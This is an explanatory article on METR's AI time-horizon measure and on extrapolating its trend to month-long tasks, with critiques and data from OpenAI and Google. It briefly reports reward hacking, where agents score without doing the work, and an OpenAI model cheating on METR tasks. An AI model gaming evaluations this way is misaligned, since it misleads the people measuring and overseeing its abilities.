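# Extrapolating AI task horizons to month-long tasks, and what could break the trend

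## How AI task horizons are measured

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that does third-party evaluations of leading AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Its funding comes mainly from private philanthropy, and it accepts free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies whose models it helps test.

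Other researchers had already suggested comparing AI systems with people by length of task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured AI systems this way in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR counts a "one-month" task as 167 hours of one person's working time (a work-month), and the paper's extrapolated trend reaches that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

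Measuring tasks by human working time puts GPT-2 from 2019 and a model from 2025 on the same scale, which this kind of projection requires. Ordinary benchmarks cannot do this because models saturate them within a year or two and scores on different tests have no common unit.

### Tasks and the people who time them

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The team wrote the remaining 66, which are single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023 that were far too weak for the other tasks.

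One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics processor code for a program that backtests financial trades, with the aim of making it thirty times faster. A program scores every task, without a human judge. Each task must also be a single coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the organisation's current figures, does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

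METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. Its contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves because they had no usable timings for them.

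These people start each task without prior context. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal job. When Kwa and colleagues tested the method on a few real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict.

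### From runs to a horizon

To test a model, METR wraps it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs the loop of action and result. The resulting agent attempts each task in several independent runs (about eight in the 2025 paper, six on the current page), each with a limit on time and text. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and rescore them. Each run is scored as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

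The last step is a logistic regression, a standard way to fit an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task. The regression finds two numbers, *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

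In an invented example, a model attempts each of five tasks six times. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the 30 runs, using base-2 logarithms, gives *h* = 64 minutes and *β* ≈ 0.97.

| Human time | Successes in 6 runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 1 | 13% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 0 | 2% |

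The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Since σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 at *x* ≈ 1.39, the curve crosses 80% at 1.39/*β* doublings below *h*. Here that is 1.43 doublings below *h*, or about 24 minutes.

Real curves are flatter than this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model's 50% horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter.

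A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when it averages 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run.

METR's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, using the time they take people as the scale. It is often mistaken for the time the system spends on a task, or for how long it can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go what a person builds up by trial and error. These horizons are mainly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but quite different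 horizons.

### The trend since 2019

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded figures for later models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

To estimate the growth rate, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, in calendar time. They got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days based on 10,000 refits to randomly redrawn task families, tasks and runs. At 80% success, the doubling time was almost the same, 204 days.

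They trust this slope more than any single horizon because some biases affect every horizon without changing the slope. If the suite happens to contain tasks that AI systems find easy for their length, for example, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope stays the same. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. METR's averages ignore failed human attempts, so a contractor who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the task's estimated length. The reanalysis accounted for the uncertainty this creates. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested because the data is lacking. If METR's stronger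 contractors took on the harder tasks, the long tasks look shorter than they should, which would change the slope.

METR chose an exponential curve partly because linear and hyperbolic curves were clearly worse fits for the models up to March 2025. (Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential because each doubling takes less time than the one before.) An S-curve, which eventually levels off, would look the same as an exponential in its early part. With no slowdown in the data yet, small changes in the inputs would greatly change the ceiling it predicts.

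The slope has changed. In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks, and recalculated the slope.

| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the earliest models, so the TH1.1 figure for the full period uses their old horizons. Both columns show a shorter doubling time for recent models. The new tasks widened this difference by lowering the horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes this to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the added tasks. New software for running the tests accounts for a small share of the change in horizons.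 This is a problem for extrapolation because revising the test, with largely the same models, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

The speed-up could be an artefact of the scale. The regression assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere each doubling adds roughly the same amount. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

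Task horizons grew more slowly through the easy stretch than after it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this kink explained the acceleration. On Lee's rounded figures, growth from 4 to 40 minutes took 21 months, or 6.3 months per doubling. Growth from o1's 40 minutes to GPT-5's 3 hours took eight months, or 3.7 months per doubling. Each rate comes from a single pair of models with wide error bars, so the exact values deserve little weight. But their order is evidence against the kink as the explanation, and the kink may even hide part of the acceleration.

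The models themselves also improved. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that 12 of 31 by an early GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. In half of its failed runs, o1 gave up too soon.

### The ceiling of the older suites

To estimate a model's horizon, a logistic fit needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

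Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper bound. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those last few months was real. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

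The series has a second break on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes in late February and 12 hours by April, when Lee reported it. Every horizon and doubling time in METR's January release predates the correction, so comparing those values with later ones mixes changes in the models with a change in the calculation.

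METR released a third suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026, alongside a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. The digest reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. It also attributes a doubling time of four months to the "original" plot, which matches the TH1.1 figure for the period since 2023 rather than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

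The longer tasks raise the maximum horizon that can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. One timed attempt at a work-month task would take 167 paid hours, so the 2,529 hours behind the whole 2025 paper would cover about 15 attempts, and nearly half of the attempts at that paper's longer tasks failed. As tasks get longer, the scale therefore has to rely more on estimates of human time instead of measurements. TH2 horizons also can't simply be added to the older trend line. A much smaller change of suite changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair comparison requires measuring the same models on both suites.

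### Compute and algorithmic progress

METR's trend line uses only the calendar date to predict the task horizon. The horizon rises over time partly because of growth in compute, the number of arithmetic operations available for training, experiments or running models, and partly because of algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Training compute is used to produce the final model, including through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to scored results. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model, for instance through the many steps of a long METR task. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so a developer with four times the training compute and methods three times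 as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Extrapolating the trend line assumes that these inputs will keep growing much as they did while METR was collecting its data.

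## Counting the doublings to a one-month task

If those inputs keep growing as they have, the date of the first month-long task depends on two numbers, the current horizon *h* and the doubling time *D*:

$$\text{time remaining} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{167\ \text{hours}}{h}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon still has to double, and multiplying it by *D* converts it into calendar time. A model with a horizon of just under 21 hours is three doublings short of 167 hours. At four months per doubling, reaching 167 hours takes a year.

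The horizon and the doubling time should come from the same task suite. The doubling times in METR's January 2026 table are for TH1.1, so the horizon should be too. That rules out the newer TH2 results of Kinniment and colleagues.

The highest TH1.1 horizon in the range METR considers reliable is at least 16 hours, the spring 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's description of this as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Going from 16 hours to a 167-hour work-month would take log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

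How long 3.4 doublings take depends on the doubling time. Three of the doubling times below are METR's. The fourth, 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, which *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the TH1.1 release, estimates for recent progress.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 16 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 10 months | February 2027 |
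| 3.6 months | Tenfold growth a year | 12 months | April 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 15 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 22 months | Early 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain. 4.3 doublings would remain if the true horizon were 8.5 hours, but 1.6 if it were 55 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, those two cases are about 10 months apart. Lee reported an even wider METR interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the same rate.

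Requiring a higher success rate makes the date later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical post from November 2026 on Ramez Naam's site, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. That leaves 5.4 doublings to a one-month task, or 5.8 if the horizon is 3 hours. If 80% horizons grow at the same rates as 50% horizons, a 4-hour horizon would reach one month between mid-2027 and early 2029.

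### Newer figures than the spring baseline

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three estimates of its time horizon, because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Depending on which estimate is used, the model is nearly four doublings short of a work-month, just over one doubling short, or already past it. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and none is a good basis for predicting when models will reach a one-month horizon.

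Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, indirectly estimated the horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours, in a chart reproduced in the post on Naam's site. He used Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Estimates like this assume that scores and horizons are still related as they were in older models. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five-point increase on a similar index from the research group Epoch AI.

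If Todd's figure is a 50% horizon, between 2.1 and 2.5 doublings remained in November 2026. The horizon would then reach one month in May or June 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, or between the end of 2027 and March 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

Growth from a 16-hour horizon in April to Todd's range of 30 to 40 hours in late November implies a doubling time of roughly 170 to 250 days, close to the long-run rate. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would have grown to more than 90 hours. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since it compares a lower bound from one method with an estimate from another, but it is a reason not to treat the 89-day row as the default.

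### The 2025 forecast and its record

Kwa and colleagues extended their 2025 trend in the same way to get a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. *Language models are doubling in power every 7 months*, a popular summary of the work, reduced this range to a single date, 2030.

Enough time has passed to check the line. One way is to start from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and apply the paper's doubling time of 207 days. From that point, a work-month is eight doublings away and the line reaches it in mid-2029, well inside the range. Later models should then have had these horizons:

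| Model | Horizon on the 207-day line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.4 hours | At least 16 hours |

The models quickly rose above the line, which would not have reached 16 hours until July 2027, about 15 months after a model did. Basing the line on a single model is crude, but starting it 50% higher would still put it at only about 4 hours in February 2026.

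The January 2026 change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, which explains some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite in late 2025, when the line was at about 2 hours 10 minutes.

This lead explains why every date in the first table falls before mid-2028, the early end of the 2025 range. Even if progress went back to one doubling every 196 days, the models would keep the two extra doublings they have already gained.

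In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher made a faster projection by supposing "we irresponsibly extrapolated" two trends to 2030. AI systems reach 167 hours by the end of 2027 if their time horizon doubles every four months, the rate since 2024, and by the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven months. The researcher expected the four-month trend to fit future models better. Counting back from the end of 2027, that trend gives a horizon of about 5 hours in April 2026, so Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of it too.

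A gap of a few months between a model and a forecast line is weak evidence that the line is wrong. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would drive very rapid progress that year. On those arguments, the 50% horizon might already have reached 8 hours. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours on the task suite used at the time, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate "but not much faster". Six months later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecast no longer looked so far off.

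### Is every doubling the same size?

The formula counts the step from 16 to 32 hours as equal to the step from 1 to 2 hours. The two steps may not be equal for an AI system, because the time a task takes a human is only a proxy for how hard the task is for AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the original paper, observes that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps. In a simple model of this, an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour of human work in the task. Ratios are then the right unit, because doubling the agent's horizon means halving that risk, whether the horizon is one hour or a hundred. Real agents fit this model only roughly. With a constant risk, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter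 and a sixth.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian tested the premise on METR's data, using item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. In an exam, a table of right and wrong answers is enough to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. Leaving out some refinements, the chance that system *j* succeeds on task *i* is

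$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \text{noise}$$

where *α* is the system's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty and *t* is the human time. METR's method in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve that in this case can only rise or stay level.

If *f* is straight, a steady rise in ability makes the horizon double at a steady rate, but if *f* has a flat stretch, the horizon moves through it quickly. The fitted curve is flat in the easy stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes.

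To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the model on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The flexible model beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for those systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

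This has a limited effect on the line's current position because the bend is far below 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. Their ability scores, rescaled to fit METR's chart, almost coincide with the horizons from the straight-line method, so the chart is a good record of ability over time even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

A forecast for month-long tasks depends on those labels, though. Even if ability grows steadily, we can predict when AI will reach a 167-hour horizon only if we know how difficult a 167-hour task is for an AI system. The longest TH1.1 tasks take about 30 hours, so there is no data on *f* for the last 2.5 of the 3.4 doublings between 16 and 167 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the relation to stay nearly straight for longer tasks, and they warn that the curve could turn unusually flat or steep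 again.

The 12 months in the 3.6-month row of the first table become 21 if every doubling past 30 hours takes twice as long as the ones before it, and 8 if each takes half as long. Refitting the existing tasks can't narrow this range. That would require longer tasks with trustworthy human times, and even in TH1.1 the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for them.

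### Starting year and statistical error

Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. At those rates, a 16-hour horizon would reach one month in 18 to 27 months. For models since 2024, METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days, far below that interval, which would shorten the wait to 10 months.

The interval correctly shows how much the slope would vary with a different sample of tasks and runs, assuming a single straight line fits the whole period. It does not account for a possible change in slope in 2024, and adding more tasks to the suite would not fix that.

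ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 supports the same conclusion. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans moved doubling times by less than 10%, which is about one month on a 12-month estimate or two on a 22-month one. Changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 moves the date by 12 months.

Estimates of horizon length are less certain than estimates of its growth rate. The reanalysis's factor of 2.3 is based on an error that ErnestScribbler assumed rather than measured, and it would shift the date by about 4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting failed human attempts has a smaller effect, making the date one to two months earlier. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals around horizons by 14%.

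Starting the trend in 2024 limits it to the models most like those still to come, but there are few of them. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models for the TH1.1 release, and the shortest window includes only those from 2024 onwards. With so few points, the slope can change quickly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. By January 2026, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite, shorter than both. Greenblatt may have measured the trend differently, but much of the change is probably due to models released in the intervening months.

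The choice of which year to start from depends on why growth sped up, so more statistics can't settle it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of total compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, predicted that the recent rate would last. The same data points are compatible with both predictions, which rest on judgements about causes.

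The disagreement over doubling time matters less as horizons grow, because fewer doublings remain. In December 2024, with eight doublings to go, doubling times of 89 and 196 days gave dates for a one-month horizon that were 28 months apart. From a 16-hour horizon, the dates are 12 months apart, and with two doublings left they would be 7 months apart. By then, uncertainty about the current horizon and the difficulty of very long tasks would matter more than uncertainty about the doubling time.

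### Why the line should not run much past a work-month

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending either trend much beyond 167 hours, because progress could be faster or slower than extrapolated. It will probably speed up once AI systems automate significant parts of AI research. Around 2030, though, the bottlenecks that Epoch AI has identified might slow the growth of compute, and progress would then fall behind the trend.

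A work-year is twelve work-months, or 3.6 doublings past a work-month. At 89 days per doubling, the trend reaches a work-year in December 2027, less than a year after it reaches a work-month. The author's median date for the automation of AI research is later, at the end of 2028, so this extrapolation holds only if AI systems can do a year's work without speeding up AI research much. At 196 days per doubling, the trend reaches a work-year in early 2030, when compute growth may be slowing, so it holds only if compute keeps growing until close to the expected shortage.

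The same author also admits that the metric does not define long horizons sharply, and describes a work-month as something like a new hire's first project, or what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in a month. That description assumes a newcomer's lack of context, which makes less sense for a work-year, because someone a year into a job is no longer new to it.

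## Whether long benchmark tasks stand for a month of real work

A month of work can be one long task or dozens of short ones, and an AI system's chance of finishing it depends heavily on which. An engineer might spend 167 hours porting a large program to another language, using its existing tests to check the result. A new employee might spend as long on a first project at an unfamiliar company. A researcher might start on one question, learn after two weeks that it was the wrong one, and spend the rest of the month on another. All three have done a month of work, but an agent that can do the port may be far from able to do the research.

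### Splitting up a month

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects time horizons above 100 hours by the end of 2026. According to AI Productivity, a website that summarised her views, she also thinks that at this length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". A month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, and several agents can work on those in parallel.

Suppose a software port divides into 40 modules of four hours each, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting any one module right. If nobody can tell the good modules from the bad ones, the chance that all 40 are right is about one in a trillion. If tests catch every failure, the agent can try again, and up to ten tries per module give it a 96% chance of finishing the whole port. A horizon of four hours would then be enough for a month of work. Real agents would do worse, because some failures repeat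 on every try and tests miss things.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a common complaint about METR's chart, that 50% success is a low bar and there is no data at 95% or 99%. How much this matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. A 50% success rate may be plenty for a software port with good tests, but even 80% is poor for work that nobody can check easily.

METR tries to exclude easily divided work from its task suite, but a software port can be only partly divided. Its modules call one another and share data formats, so changing one can break several others, and someone has to keep track of the overall design.

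The new employee's project is harder to split. Much of the difficulty is learning the codebase and the company's unwritten rules, and two people splitting the project would both have to learn them. The research project can't be divided in advance, because the third week's work depends on what happened in the second.

### Who marks the work, and whose time counts

A port can be checked against the old program, which defines what the new one should do. METR's long tasks also come with a definition of what the software should do. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one in which the software has to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. People took 23 hours 37 minutes on average, working from a 3,000-word specification. In a company, writing that specification would often be a substantial part of the job.

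Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real software fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, because of poor code quality and violated conventions. A manager would check a new employee's code for the same problems.

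Lee also points out that people at work may disagree about whether a task was done well, and that the goal may change during the work. Employers struggle to judge human workers on projects that last weeks or months, so there is no existing standard to apply to AI systems. One timed attempt at a 160-hour task would also cost METR at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

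How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to a codebase, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that ratio held for long tasks, a newcomer's month of work (167 hours) would take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours, or roughly one to four working days. Reaching tasks that take a maintainer a month would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The delay is probably shorter, because newcomers become familiar with a codebase as they spend months working on it.

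### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an article for the publication Transformer, builds his critique on that list:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much value judgement it needs.
- The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents.
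- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment mostly stays as it is unless the agent changes it.

The paper divides these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scores every task of a minute or longer on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues this should have been the paper's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

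The 30% figure covers models only up to early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. The growth rate matters more than the level for an extrapolation, and Kwa and colleagues found similar improvement over time on the messier and the tidier tasks. This supports the trend, but only to a limited extent, because a program scores the messier tasks too.

Witkin also criticizes the human timings. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional network of METR's staff. They made 563 attempts, which left around three successful timings for each of the 97 tasks that METR used. Witkin objects that the engineers, who were paid $50 to $100 an hour, earned more by working slowly.

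Hourly pay gave the people being timed a reason to work slowly, but their bonuses rewarded speed. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $100 an hour could earn an extra $100 by taking an hour longer, but would risk losing a $400 bonus for being fastest. The small sample from a single network is a fairer criticism, but it mostly affects the level of the trend line. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would halve, and the projected date for reaching a work-month would be one doubling time later.

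The leaked answers Witkin describes could also affect the slope. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could confirm 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite. Eleven of them contain tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks are public but the solutions aren't. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for an ability it may not have. If newer models have memorised more, some of the growth is spurious, though Witkin doesn't show how much.

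Even with perfect timings and no leaks, the time-horizon trend could keep rising on benchmarks and fail to describe real work, because of how researchers choose the tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Such a suite favors work at which AI is already improving and tends to leave out work that looks hopeless for the next two years. The trend therefore doesn't show when AI systems will be able to do the work left out.

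The same note gives reasons to doubt that one horizon covers every kind of work. Horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models interpret images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. If human time doesn't predict success on those jobs, models have no meaningful time horizon on them.

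Benchmark scores have previously been a poor guide to the ability they were meant to measure. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed human performance on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, the argument over realism relied mostly on benchmarks. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well coding agents had handled requests from the company's own researchers from January to July. An AI classifier assessed whether the agent had succeeded in each session and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months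 involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates also vary widely by kind of work. Some of the figures below come from OpenAI's post and others from two press accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

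| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The table mixes broad and narrow categories, and part of the spread in rates may come from differences in task length, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than writing serving code. Still, the table gives some reason to doubt that coding benchmarks carry over to real work, because two of the three lowest rates are for building software, the activity that METR's suite mainly measures.

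In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict this, because that figure covers whatever researchers happened to ask for, whether or not the task was well defined.

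Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates 80% horizons for real research work from OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google. Google DeepMind published that chart, which covers a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. The estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment, which Naam made because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

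He then compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from Epoch AI's capabilities index, using the past relation between index scores and METR's results. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The horizon predicted in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, is more than 100 times too long.

Naam accepts that the newcomer's lack of context explains some of this gap, perhaps a factor of ten. That would leave a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. Using the factor of 18 at the top of METR's range would leave only about two. These adjustments are valid only if the companies' estimates refer to an insider's hours. OpenAI describes its estimates as the time "a human" would take, so the newcomer's lack of context could explain most of the gap or very little.

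The agents can be useful even if their 80% horizon is low. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An agent that often fails can still be very useful to people who check its results and ask again.

### Slow growth or a low level?

A constant gap would delay the trend but not break it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each and about 32 months at METR's long-run rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

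OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At success rates of about a quarter to a third, the length of task they could handle therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is no slower than METR's trend since 2019.

Fitting METR's S-curve to the same four percentages gives rough time horizons. The fit assigns every task the geometric midpoint of its group's length range, either 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes.

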